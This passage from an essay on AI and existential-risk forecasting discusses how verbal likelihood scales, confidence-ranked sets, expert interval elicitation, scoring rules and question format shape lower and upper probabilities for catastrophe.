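Most quantitative models of AI forecast what it will be able to do and when. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) rated software tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and found that the length of task AI systems can complete with 50% reliability had doubled about every seven months since 2019. For its scenario *AI 2027* (2025), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used such trends to estimate a probability distribution for when AI will surpass the best human programmers. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models how investment in computing could lead to automation and economic growth.

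Other models estimate the harm from misuse. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) breaks cyberattacks into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage they do. It then simulates the total loss many times. Some inputs are expert judgements, and others come from language models that stand in for experts. A set built from such simulations would therefore still be partly a survey of opinion.

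These models don't form an ensemble for extinction, because they don't estimate the same thing. The 20 climate studies all give a distribution for the same number. The AI models give a date, a rate of growth or a sum of money, and none models whether humanity survives. To turn a forecast date for superhuman programmers into a probability of extinction, someone has to add the probabilities that such systems will have harmful aims, that they will be able to act on those aims, and that nobody will stop them. Those probabilities come from judgement, and the sceptics and concerned forecasters in the adversarial collaboration disagreed mainly about them.

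The models' forecasts of capabilities also have little independent support. Several extend the same few trends in computing power and benchmark scores, so a break in one trend would make them all wrong together. The four language models that the Forecasting Research Institute questioned estimated the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe directly, but they are better classed as forecasters, because nobody can change one assumption in the mechanism that produced an estimate and recalculate it.

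Timeline models could still supply one part of a set. The institute's expert panel put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Suppose, for simplicity, that progress can only be slow or rapid, and that one timeline model gives rapid progress a 20% chance and another gives it 60%. The overall probability is then 3.6% under the first model and 6.8% under the second. The models' disagreement about timing produces that range, but the 2% and the 10% come from the experts.

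## Can verbal likelihood terms be turned into probability intervals?

Scientific assessments often draw on both models and expert opinion, then report the result with a word such as "unlikely". Some publish a table that gives each word a range of probabilities. A decision maker could look up the word and use the ends of the range as her lower and upper probabilities. She would then have a set of priors without running a survey or building a model.

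### The IPCC's words and numbers

The best-known table of likelihood terms comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) lists seven main terms and three extra ones, marked here with an asterisk.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
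| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | over 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, since anything "exceptionally unlikely" is also "very unlikely" and "unlikely", so all the low terms have a lower probability of zero. Mastrandrea and colleagues describe the boundaries as "fuzzy", and prefer that authors with enough information give a numerical range, such as 90–95%.

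The IPCC's second scale, confidence, describes how well founded a finding is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, and combine the two into one of five levels, from very low to very high. Confidence is not a probability. We can be very confident, for example, that two fair dice have only a 1 in 36 chance of showing a double six.

Under these rules, many existential risks might get no interval at all. The guidance asks for high or very high confidence before authors state a likelihood, although they have sometimes stated one with medium confidence. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should report only that. They also shouldn't write "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?* reports criticism that authors applied the framework inconsistently and that the differences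 between its scales remain unclear.

The probability range for each word also stays the same width however much evidence there is. In four of its first five assessments, from 1990 to 2013, the IPCC gave the same range for climate sensitivity, 1.5°C to 4.5°C, although the research behind it had grown greatly. Only the confidence level could reflect that growth, so a set of probabilities built from the likelihood word alone would not have shown it.

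### What readers think the words mean

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the IPCC's likelihood terms as intended. They showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability its authors had in mind, and the lowest and highest values the authors could have meant. One group saw only the sentences, and another could also consult the IPCC's table at any time. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside each term. One of these groups saw the IPCC's ranges, and the other saw narrower ones.

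Few readers gave a range that fell wholly inside the official one. For "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely", between 3% and 9% did so without the table, and between 6% and 24% did with it. Readers did better only on "more likely than not", which officially covers half the scale, where about 40% of each group gave a range inside the official one. For "very unlikely", about half the readers in each group gave ranges entirely above 10%.

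This is a strict test, because a reader who answered 0–12% for "very unlikely" would count as only partly right. Some of the sentences were also hard to follow, such as "it is unlikely that future tropical cyclones … will not become more intense". Smithson, Budescu and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Never Say "Not"* (2011) and found that negative wording made people's readings worse. That matters for existential risk because most of the useful terms contain "unlikely".

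*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a much larger study, with almost 11,000 valid responses to eight IPCC sentences from 25 samples of the public in 17 languages. It reports that every sample read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. "Very likely" officially means at least 90%, but according to Fordham University the vast majority took it to mean around 70%. *Lost in translation?* finds that Chinese readers' interpretations differed from the official meanings much more than British readers' did.

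Printing the official range beside each term raised the share of estimates that fell within it from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely" and from 19% to 37% for "very likely". About two thirds of the estimates still fell outside the range, even though readers could see it.

Budescu recommends always printing the numbers, removing the overlaps and redrawing the ranges to fit ordinary usage. He and his colleagues derived new cut-offs from American answers and tried them on British and Australian ones. About 40% of the answers fitted the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Redrawing the ranges would help the public but make the scale less useful for rare disasters. People use "very unlikely" for probabilities well above the IPCC's range, so the new range would be wider and reach further from zero.

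Even professionals, who can look up the official ranges, misread likelihood terms. Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023), in *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*, examined how regional planners used the "likely" range for sea level in the IPCC's 2013 report. The IPCC meant a probability of about two thirds. In four of the five regional assessments that relied on the figures without an IPCC author's help, planners read the range as 90%, and none of the five used the intended meaning. If the remaining probability is split equally between the two sides, the intended chance of a rise above the range was about 17%, but planners who read the range as 90% would have put it at 5%.

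The mistake is understandable, because the range ran from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the model results, which would normally mean a 90% probability. The IPCC had lowered the probability to allow for errors in the models themselves, and explained this in a footnote. This added a margin that a cautious decision maker might want, but most of the planners unknowingly removed it by reading the range as 90%.

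### Larger sets for higher stakes

Likelihood terms alone leave out the confidence level, and most decision rules have no place for it. In 2017, Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, in *Climate Change Assessments*, proposed a method that uses both, based on an earlier decision rule of Hill's. It has four steps:

1. Rank the possible probability distributions by how plausible they are in light of the evidence. Several can share a rank.
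2. Form a small set, L₀, from the most plausible distributions. Add the next rank to get L₁, and continue outwards, so that each set contains the previous one.
3. Match each set to a confidence level. Larger sets get higher levels, because we can be more confident that a larger set contains the right distribution.
4. Decide how much confidence the decision needs, given what is at stake. Take the smallest set that reaches that level and apply maxmin or alpha-maxmin to it.

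In their example, a forecaster's best estimate of the chance of rain tomorrow is between 40% and 60%. She is more confident that it lies between 30% and 70%, and more confident still that it lies between 10% and 90%. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella could use the first range, while the organiser of an expensive outdoor wedding might use the third.

The IPCC's findings imply ranges like these. In its 2013 report, the IPCC found with medium confidence that climate sensitivity was very unlikely to exceed 6°C, which means a probability of at most 10%. It also found with high confidence that sensitivity was likely to be between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, which means a probability of at least 66%. That leaves at most 34% for values outside the range, so the probability of more than 6°C is at most 34% with high confidence. Bradley and colleagues found no case where the IPCC stated two such intervals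 for one outcome, and they recommend that it do so.

When the method is applied to a catastrophe, increasing the price of protection and the possible loss in proportion can reverse the decision. Suppose a panel of scientists produces the three sets below. Each of a thousand districts would lose 1,000 in the catastrophe, and each can pay 1 for local protection that removes a tenth of its own risk. A national government could instead buy the same protection for all of them for 1,000, against a total loss of 1,000,000. In both cases, the threshold for buying protection is a 1% probability of catastrophe.

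| Confidence | Probability of catastrophe | Most a district would pay under maxmin | Most the government would pay under maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 0.2–0.6% | 0.6 | 600 |
| High | 0.1–2% | 2 | 2,000 |
| Very high | 0.01–10% | 10 | 10,000 |

If the smaller stakes call for medium confidence and the larger ones for high confidence, every district declines the protection and the government buys it. Ordinary maxmin with a fixed set would treat the two cases alike. Bradley and colleagues think it reasonable to be more careful when more is at stake, and many people would agree. But here the thousand small decisions together have the same costs and consequences as the single large one. To avoid the conflict, the districts would have to base their confidence level on their combined stakes.

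The method usefully separates scientific judgement from caution. Scientists rank the distributions, and the public or its representatives decide how much confidence to demand. Under ordinary maxmin, whoever chooses the single set may be expressing caution as well as beliefs. The method also needs only a ranking of the distributions, whereas the smooth ambiguity model needs a numerical weight for each one, which the IPCC's confidence levels can't provide.

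For existential risk, however, the stakes are about as high as they can be, so the method will usually select the largest available set, which may be very large. Bradley and colleagues concede that the distributions needed for very high confidence might be "a sprawling menagerie", with probabilities too imprecise to be informative. If the range runs from near 0 to near 1, a maxmin chooser would again buy almost any safeguard. She can avoid this by settling for less confidence, but the theory doesn't determine how much confidence a threat to humanity requires.

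Confidence levels are also hard to compare between panels, because "high confidence" has no agreed standard. And if a panel has high confidence in each of ten separate intervals, the method implies high confidence that all ten are right. If high confidence instead meant a 90% chance of being right, ten independent intervals would all be right only 35% of the time. Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that some people will find the method's implication implausible.

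### Can anyone rank the distributions?

A critical paper, *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, argues that scientists cannot carry out the first step. The objection depends on what the ranked distributions represent. Most of the spread in the published distributions for climate sensitivity reflects our ignorance of its value rather than randomness in nature. If the distributions instead described physical chances, like the bias of a coin, confidence could simply be how sure we are that a set contains the true chance.

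The distributions could instead represent reasonable degrees of belief given all the evidence. Then the authors would need a collection of such distributions, which they hardly ever have. They would also need a principled way to rank distributions that all fit the evidence, and the critic knows of no attempt to find one. Every distribution in the collection would reflect the same evidence, which rules out Bradley and colleagues' suggestion that a higher confidence level means more evidence supports a set.

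Ranking the published distributions doesn't solve the problem, because most studies use only part of the evidence. Suppose two independent studies each start from even odds that climate sensitivity is below 2°C, and each lowers the probability to 10%. Each study's evidence multiplies the odds by 1/9, so someone who accepts both should put the probability at about 1.2%. But a set made from the two published answers contains only 10%, and no ranking or weighted average of them can produce 1.2%.

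Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025) reply in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment* that the critic has misunderstood them on two points. They defend trading precision for confidence, which lets authors be more confident in a finding by widening its interval, and attribute the opposition to "an overzealous Bayesianism". They also deny that their proposal commits the IPCC to any one procedure for producing confidence judgements, and add that the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report already used a version of the procedure the critic rejects.

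The defence of the trade-off is convincing. Someone who can't say whether a risk is 1% or 3% may still have good grounds for saying it is below 10%. The denial is less helpful to someone building a set of probabilities, because she needs a procedure and the proposal doesn't provide one.

The sea-level chapter of the Sixth Assessment Report gives an example of nested sets. As Kopp and colleagues describe, the chapter uses several distributions for the rise by 2100, based on different ways of modelling the ice sheets. Its medium-confidence range combines two distributions based on large collections of ice-sheet models. A wider range also includes one model in which tall ice cliffs collapse and one distribution from a structured survey of experts.

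The chapter gave the wider range *low* confidence, whereas Bradley and colleagues would give it a higher level than the narrow one. Both ratings make sense. The wider range depends on collapsing ice cliffs, for which the evidence is weak, but it is safer to claim that the rise will stay within the wider range than within the narrow one. A minister who asked for "the higher-confidence range" could therefore get either, depending on whose terminology her advisers followed.

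Coastal planners already use a wider set of projections when more is at stake. An IPCC report in 2019 noted that people planning critical infrastructure often look beyond the likely range, while those whose investments are easy to adapt often don't. In 2018, California advised using the 83rd percentile of sea-level projections when risk aversion was low and an extreme scenario when it was high. Kopp and colleagues trace that scenario to a US government estimate of the highest plausible global rise, 2.5 metres by 2100.

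The critic's point about partial evidence is weaker for surveys, because forecasters usually try to take everything they know into account. But the ranking is harder for existential risk. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration would centre it on distributions near 0.12%, and the concerned group would centre it on those near 20%. An organiser could find an outer set that both groups accept, but couldn't choose the inner sets without favouring one group.

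### The bottom of the scale

The lowest IPCC term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers probabilities from 0 to 1%. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and some forecasters put it below one in a million. The term covers both estimates, so a maxmin chooser who relies on it uses 1% for each. She would pay up to 1 for a safeguard that removes a tenth of the risk of losing 1,000. Using the forecasters' own numbers, she would pay at most 0.38 given the median estimate and 0.0001 given the lower ones.

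Another problem is that the terms overlap, so an author can choose a vaguer one without saying anything false. An event with a probability of 0.38% is "exceptionally unlikely", but it is also "very unlikely" and "unlikely". The upper probabilities for these terms are 1%, 10% and 33%, respectively. Under maxmin, an author who chooses "unlikely" over "exceptionally unlikely" just because it is plainer could make the price worth paying 33 times higher.

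The total also depends on how finely the panel divides the risk. If it lists ten mutually exclusive routes to extinction and calls each exceptionally unlikely, the upper probability of extinction by one of these routes is 10%. If it assesses all ten together and calls them exceptionally unlikely, the upper probability is 1%. A panel that reports in words should therefore assess the total risk as well as its parts.

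Alpha-maxmin doesn't remove these difficulties, because the lower probability for every term for low likelihood is zero. With α = 0.5, for example, any event the panel calls "exceptionally unlikely" gets a score of 0.5%, whatever probability the panel had in mind.

### Scales that governments use

Intelligence agencies have similar tables, but their lowest bands are even less suitable. The US standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, starts with "almost no chance" or "remote" at 1–5%, followed by "very unlikely" at 5–20%. It has no term for probabilities below 1%. The British equivalent, the probability yardstick, starts with a "remote chance" of up to 5%, followed by "highly unlikely" at 10–20%. These scales suit questions such as whether a government will fall this year, where the difference between 0.1% and 0.01% seldom matters.

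The UK's National Risk Register, a public list of emergencies the country might face, has finer low bands. The 2023 edition uses five bands in total: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. For accidents and natural hazards, these are probabilities over five years, so we have to convert forecasts for 2100 to five-year probabilities before comparing them. In the tournament, the AI experts' median forecast was a 3% chance of extinction from AI over 78 years. If the risk is constant over time, that is just under 0.2% per five years, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 0.02%. Both estimates therefore fall in the lowest band, even though one is about eight times the other.

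The register puts a pandemic in the 5–25% band and gives it the highest impact rating. The entry describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" with up to 840,000 deaths in the UK, a little over 1% of the population. A health ministry could use 5% and 25% as bounds when deciding how much protective equipment to store. But the band is of little use for estimating the probability of a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, which would presumably be much rarer. The same edition lists AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge to which the register assigns no likelihood band.

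The register's three middle bands each span a factor of five, so within them a maxmin chooser overstates the panel's estimate by at most a factor of five. Five more bands of the same proportions below 0.2% would reach one in a million and separate the superforecasters' estimate from the AI experts'. But it is doubtful whether people could use such bands reliably. In the test that accompanied the tournament, a change of format moved the public's median estimate of extinction risk from 5% to one in 30 million, a wider range than the five extra bands would cover together.

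Verbal likelihood terms are most useful for summarising a panel's findings for the public and least useful for calculation. If an assessment of AI risk calls an outcome "unlikely" without publishing a table that matches such terms to probabilities, two ministers could build very different sets of probabilities from the same sentence. They would do better to ask the assessment's writers which numbers they had in mind.

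## Can experts be asked for lower and upper probabilities directly?

A decision maker who distrusts likelihood words can ask each expert for the lowest and highest probabilities the expert would accept for an event. An expert who answers "between 1% and 5%" has supplied her own small set of priors. The panel's answers can then show how unsure each expert is and how far the experts disagree. But the numbers help only if all the experts understand them in the same way and have a reason to report them honestly.

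### Two prices for one bet

Walley defines lower and upper probabilities by betting behaviour. Suppose a ticket pays 100 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. An expert's lower probability is the highest price she would pay for the ticket, and her upper probability is the lowest price she would sell it for, both as a share of 100. If she would pay up to 1 and sell for 5 or more, her range is 1% to 5%, and at prices in between she prefers not to trade. If the two prices are the same, that is her fair price, and it gives an ordinary probability.

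An interviewer needs to ask only about buying, because selling a ticket on an event is equivalent to buying one on the event *not* happening. An expert who sells the ticket for 5 gains 5 if the event doesn't happen and loses 95 if it does. Paying 95 for the opposite ticket gives her the same results. Her upper probability for an event is therefore one minus her lower probability that it won't happen.

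A maxmin chooser's set of priors can be inferred exactly from her prices, because buying looks worst at her lowest probability and selling looks worst at her highest. This doesn't work for other people. For example, an alpha-maxmin chooser with the same priors, from 1% to 5%, and α = 0.75 would pay up to 2 and sell for 4, so the set inferred from her prices would be too narrow. Anyone who suspects that her opponent knows more will also widen the gap between her prices to protect herself, and against an opponent who already knows the answer, the only safe prices are 0 and 100.

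Bets on extinction have a worse problem, because nobody would be left to settle them if extinction happened. A ticket that pays only if humanity goes extinct is therefore worthless to the buyer, and her buying price is zero however likely she thinks extinction is. Survivors could settle a bet on the death of a tenth of humanity, but in a ruined economy the winnings may be worth far less than their face value.

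One way to bet on extinction is to pay the worried person first and have her repay more later if the world still exists. But it is hard to infer small probabilities from the terms of such a loan. Over 25 years, a 5% chance of extinction raises the fair repayment by about as much as an increase in the annual interest rate from 3% to 3.2%, and few people know their own preferences about interest that precisely. So an interviewer has to ask what the expert *would* pay if someone could settle the bet and money kept its value. The interviewer can use this question to explain what the lower and upper probabilities mean, but the expert has nothing at stake in answering it.

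A sceptic may also wonder why someone who can't give one exact probability should be able to give two. The usual reply is that an expert who is unsure where her range ends can widen it. But how much she widens it depends on her caution, so two experts with identical evidence may give ranges of very different widths.

### Ranges that can miss

An epidemiologist who is 80% sure that a city will have between 400 and 600 measles cases next year has given a range for a quantity. She may have a single, precise probability distribution in mind, and in a year anyone can check whether the true number fell inside the range. If she says instead that the probability of an engineered pandemic is between 1% and 5%, she has given a range for a probability, which can't be checked in the same way because we can observe only whether the pandemic occurs.

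We can weakly check such ranges if an expert gives many of them. If she gives 1–5% to each of a hundred unrelated events and twenty of them happen, her ranges were too low. If none happens, we learn less, because there would be a 37% chance of that even if every event had a probability of 1%. An expert who always answers 0–100% will also pass every time.

When experts forecast quantities, organisers can penalise such evasions. *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts* (Konek, 2023) describes how the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions of cases, hospital admissions and deaths in the United States, scored its modelling teams. For an 80% range, the penalty is the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the truth falls outside it. If the city has 650 cases, the penalty is 200 + 500 = 700 for the range of 400–600 and 400 for a range of 300–700. By November 2021, the hub was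 combining the ten models with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks and giving more weight to the most accurate of them.

Researchers usually find that people's ranges for quantities are too narrow. Ranges that people describe as 90% certain typically contain the truth only about half the time. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman, in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2004), found that ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be, and that the size of the error varied greatly with how they asked for the range. Experts tend to centre their ranges closer to the truth than novices do, but they also make them narrower, so their ranges can end up containing the truth no more often than novices' ranges do.

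A better procedure can reduce the error. In the older three-point method, an interviewer asks for a low value, a high value and a best guess, and sets the confidence level in advance, say at 80%. In the four-step method, the expert chooses the low and high values and then says how confident she is that the truth lies between them. An analyst can then rescale her range to 80%. If her best guess is 50 and she is 60% confident in a range of 40–70, multiplying the distance from 50 to each end by 80/60 gives an 80% range of about 37–77.

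Speirs‐Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested these methods in three studies, two with experts on infectious disease and public health (21 and 24 participants) and one with 34 ecologists and biologists. Across the studies, 80% ranges contained the truth 68.1% of the time, which is 11.9 points short but much closer than in earlier research. In the two studies that compared the methods, the four-step version did better by 0.61 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 1.18. The extra step probably helps, but its benefit could be anything from trivial to large.

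Asking several people also helps. Park and Budescu (2015), in *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*, reanalysed data from Soll and Klayman and from a later study, and found that combining people's ranges can reduce the usual overconfidence. Their methods included averaging the ends of the ranges and taking an envelope from the lowest low value to the highest high value, which is the counterpart of the convex hull.

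It seems likely that experts who give overly narrow ranges for measles cases also give overly narrow ranges for the probability of extinction, but nobody can measure how much too narrow the extinction ranges are or tell how to correct them. Suppose an expert says 1–3% and her range is only 40% as wide as it should be. Stretching it around its midpoint gives −0.5% to 4.5%, but a probability can't be negative. Stretching it on a logarithmic scale gives 0.4% to 6.8%. A maxmin chooser using the original range would pay up to 3 for the safeguard that removes a tenth of the risk of losing 1,000. She would pay up to 4.5 with the first correction and 6.8 with the second.

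### Rewarding an honest range

Organisers who want honest probabilities often use a strictly proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the best expected score only if she reports what she believes. The Brier score is the best-known example. A forecaster who reports q receives a penalty of (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. If her true probability is p, her expected penalty is

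p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²,

which is smallest when q = p.

The obvious ways of scoring a range all reward experts for misreporting it. If we score an expert by whichever end of her range is closer to the outcome, she can avoid any penalty by answering 0–100%. If we score the end that is further away, an expert whose range is 1–5% does better by reporting 1% alone, because the penalty is the same if the event happens and smaller if it doesn't. If we average the penalties for the two ends, she does better by reporting 3% alone, whether or not the event happens.

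Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane showed in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (2012) that no cleverer formula will work. No continuous scoring rule that produces a single number is strictly proper for lower and upper probabilities. (Continuous means that a tiny change in the answer never makes the penalty jump.)

A short argument shows why. Any such rule assigns each range two penalties, one for when the event happens and one for when it doesn't. Suppose the ends of a 1–5% range change gradually, passing through other ranges without repeating any, until the range is 1–5% again. The first penalty changes smoothly and finishes where it began, so two different ranges along the way must have the same first penalty. Whichever of those two has the lower second penalty is at least as good as the other whether or not the event happens. An expert whose true range is the other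 one therefore has no reason to report it. Single probabilities avoid this problem because they lie along a line, where returning to the start means going back through the same points.

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, prove a harsher version. They require an honest report to score at least as well as any other under every probability in the expert's set. A completely ignorant expert's set runs from 0 to 1, so her honest answer, "0–100%", must score at least as well as any other answer whether or not the event happens. Every other expert could then give that answer without losing anything. The only way to keep them honest is to give every answer the same score, which rewards nobody for telling the truth.

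Some philosophers see this as trouble for sets of priors in general. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use it to argue that Joyce can't keep both his view that beliefs are rational because of their accuracy and his view that a set of probabilities represents them best. A defender of sets can answer that a person torn between several probabilities will naturally be torn between several reports, so the theorem describes ambiguity without showing that it is irrational.

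Seidenfeld and his co-authors gave up on scoring with a single number. They instead rank reports by several scores in a fixed order of priority, with later scores only breaking ties. This method is strictly proper for ranges about a single event. Konek objects that many uses need one smoothly varying score, for example to train a neural network to produce ranges. His own rules combine two kinds of error, accepting bets that lose and passing up bets that would have won. They don't always reward honesty, and he thinks this can be useful. An excessively nervous forecaster may give a range too wide to be informative, and a score that pushes her to narrow it could extract information she was holding back. Health officials might prefer a score that pushes forecasters towards more caution.

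That defence suits an organiser who wants usable forecasts. It suits someone less well if she wants her set to represent the evidence and to add caution separately through α, because the scoring rule would make the answers more cautious or bolder before she saw them. Konek's method is also unfinished. He has a construction for events with three possible outcomes, but it depends on two unproved conjectures.

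Singh and colleagues propose that the decision maker resolve the expert's indecision by announcing in advance how she will turn the expert's range into a decision, and by paying the expert a share of the result. This isn't enough on its own, because if the expert knows that a maxmin chooser will buy safeguards according to the upper probability, reporting 5% earns her the same as reporting 1–5%. So the decision maker chooses the weights on the two ends of the range at random after receiving the report, and tells the expert only how likely each set of weights is.

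In a simplified version, the organiser draws a random weight w, averages the two ends of the expert's reported range with weight w on the lower end and 1 − w on the upper end, and applies the Brier score to the result. An expert whose true range is 1–5% would like the organiser to use the average that the same w gives for that range. If she reports a flat 3%, the organiser's number matches hers only when w is one half. To make them match for every w, she must report both ends truthfully.

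The method assumes that the expert values her own payment using the organiser's weights. Someone torn between 1% and 5% has no obvious reason to use those weights. If she judges her fee by its worst case instead, she will report a single probability of 5%, because her expected penalty is greatest at her upper probability. There are also practical gaps. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026), a paper on cautious machine classification, describes the closest recent work on scoring sets of probabilities as mainly theoretical, without a fully operational protocol.

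Neither these rules nor the ordinary Brier score can reward a forecast of extinction, so on that question experts who give ranges are no worse off than those who give single numbers. The theorem is a bigger problem for questions that resolve, because a decision maker can't use one simple score to build track records that show which experts give good ranges, although one such score is enough to compare experts who give single probabilities.

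### People who would rather give a range

Many people have ranges to report. In *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?* (2022), Pamela Giustinelli, Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari used the US Health and Retirement Study to examine older Americans' expectations about dementia and long-term care. Respondents could say that their probability was imprecise and give a range. Nearly half of them held imprecise probabilities, and almost a third of those with a precise probability rounded it.

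These people were judging their own health, which they presumably knew more about than anyone knows about human extinction. If a survey accepts only single numbers, someone with a range of 1–10% has to pick one, and whether she writes 1%, 5% or 10% may depend on little more than her mood. Some people also write 50% to mean that they have no idea. People answer exactly 0%, 50% or 100% less often when they mark a position on a visual scale than when they write a number, and the difference is larger for people who are less comfortable with numbers.

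### Percentages or odds

The format of a question can shift answers by far more than the width of any range an expert is likely to state. In the survey of 912 college graduates that accompanied the XPT, the median probability was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants to complete the phrase "1 in X" after showing them ten example probabilities, including a 1-in-2 chance that a coin lands tails, a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1-in-10-million chance that a newborn becomes US president.

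When the question used odds instead of percentages, the median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, and the median for AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million. Both medians fell by a factor of more than half a million. A maxmin chooser who used the median for any cause as her upper probability would pay up to 5 for the safeguard with the percentages, but less than 0.00001 with the odds.

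The follow-up asked for odds instead of percentages and used examples that included several extremely rare events, so we can't tell which change mattered. Percentages may draw people towards whole numbers between 1 and 99, while odds may remind them of lotteries. The rare examples may also have lowered answers. Testing two more versions would separate the effects: percentages with the same rare examples, and odds with only common ones, such as the 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five.

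The experiment gives little evidence about which answer is closer to people's real beliefs, and perhaps most of them had no settled belief to report. Experts should be less easily swayed, because many had thought about the risks before the tournament and superforecasters handle small probabilities more often than most people do. But a much weaker effect would still matter. If asking for odds lowered the AI experts' median by a factor of a thousand, far less than the public's fell, their 3% chance of extinction from AI would become about 1 in 33,000. Even a factor of ten would lower it to 0.3%, below the safeguard's threshold of 1%.

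In the 2024 interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, acknowledged that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". The institute's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* lists finding and validating better methods for such forecasts as one of five topics for future tournaments.

Asking for ranges doesn't solve this, because an expert who is thinking in percentages will probably give a range in the same region, such as 2–10%. An interviewer could ask for the range both as percentages and as "1 in X" odds, and show the expert any contradiction. An expert who has said 3% and then 1 in 100,000 can say which answer she stands by, or admit that she can't choose between them. Keeping both numbers without asking her would be a poor substitute, because a maxmin chooser would then use the higher one.

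### Conflict and imprecision

Two panels can produce the same hull for different reasons. If one expert puts the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1% and another puts it at 5%, the hull comes from conflict between precise estimates. If both experts say that the probability is somewhere between 0.1% and 5%, the hull comes from imprecision, and the experts agree completely. A maxmin chooser who uses the full hull treats the two panels alike.

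Insurers price conflicting estimates differently from imprecise ones. In *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance* (2007), Laure Cabantous asked 78 French actuaries to price risks. They charged more when the probability was ambiguous than when they knew it, and more when the ambiguity came from conflict than when it came from imprecision. *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (2011), by Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues, found a less uniform pattern among American insurers, who tended to charge more for conflict than for imprecision when they priced floods and hurricanes, but less when they priced house fires.

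*Aggregating Imprecise or Conflicting Beliefs* (Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker, 2012) reports two experiments in which people treated conflicting advice differently from imprecise advice that contained equivalent information. They gave extra weight to advisers who expressed certainty. An expert who wants influence therefore has a motive to sound surer than she is, and the paper concludes that incentives for honesty are especially important when advisers express certainty.

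The weight sets described earlier treat the two cases differently as well. If expert i has a set of priors Cᵢ, the rule that Hill derives gives the decision maker the set

C = {Σλᵢpᵢ : λ in Λ, pᵢ in Cᵢ}.

For a single event, her upper probability is the highest weighted average of the experts' upper ends, and her lower probability is the lowest weighted average of their lower ends, using any weights allowed by Λ. The table shows the results for three panels of two experts.

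| What the two experts say | Equal weights | Each weight between 30% and 70% | Any weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 5% | 2.55% | 1.57–3.53% | 0.1–5% |
| 0.1–1% and 2–5% | 1.05–3% | 0.67–3.8% | 0.1–5% |
| 0.1–5% and 0.1–5% | 0.1–5% | 0.1–5% | 0.1–5% |

Limiting the weights reduces the imprecision that comes from conflict between experts, but not the imprecision they share. So under maxmin, no set of weights can make the decision maker pay more for the safeguard in the first panel than in the last, whereas the French actuaries priced the risk higher in the first.

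Each treatment can be defended. If both experts say 0.1–5%, neither has given a reason to exclude part of the range, whereas two precise experts have at least offered reasons to think the truth is near one of their numbers. The actuaries may have reasoned that if two confident experts contradict each other, at least one is badly wrong, and perhaps both are. The evidence on overconfidence supports that suspicion. But it is a reason to doubt the experts' precision, which the decision maker can address more directly by asking for ranges or widening the experts' answers.

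Ranges also make it easier for an expert to manipulate the panel's result. One very wide range can noticeably raise the panel's average upper probability. A single answer of 100% would raise it just as much but would look absurd, while a range of 1–100% can seem modest. The decision maker can reasonably ask experts to justify each end of their range separately.

Some experts will find any sharp cutoff to their range artificial. Hill extends his result to experts who give less plausible probabilities larger penalties instead of excluding them, and the decision maker can penalise less plausible weightings in the same way. This approach can represent an answer such as "probably 1–2%, and I doubt it's as high as 5%", but somebody has to put numbers on the penalties.

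Surveys that accept only one number can also make imprecision look like disagreement. Two respondents who both believe the probability is "somewhere between 0.1% and 5%" might write 0.5% and 4%, and the organisers would record different views. Averaging these answers with nearly equal weights would then remove most of the ambiguity both respondents felt. Asking for a range first and then a single best estimate would show how often this happens.

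## What happens to intervals in a multi-step estimate?

An expert who can't give a useful range for the probability of extinction may find it easier to give ranges for the separate steps that would lead to it. Whoever builds the set of priors then has to combine those ranges into one for extinction, and the method they use can make the set much wider or narrower than the experts intended.

### Carlsmith's six steps

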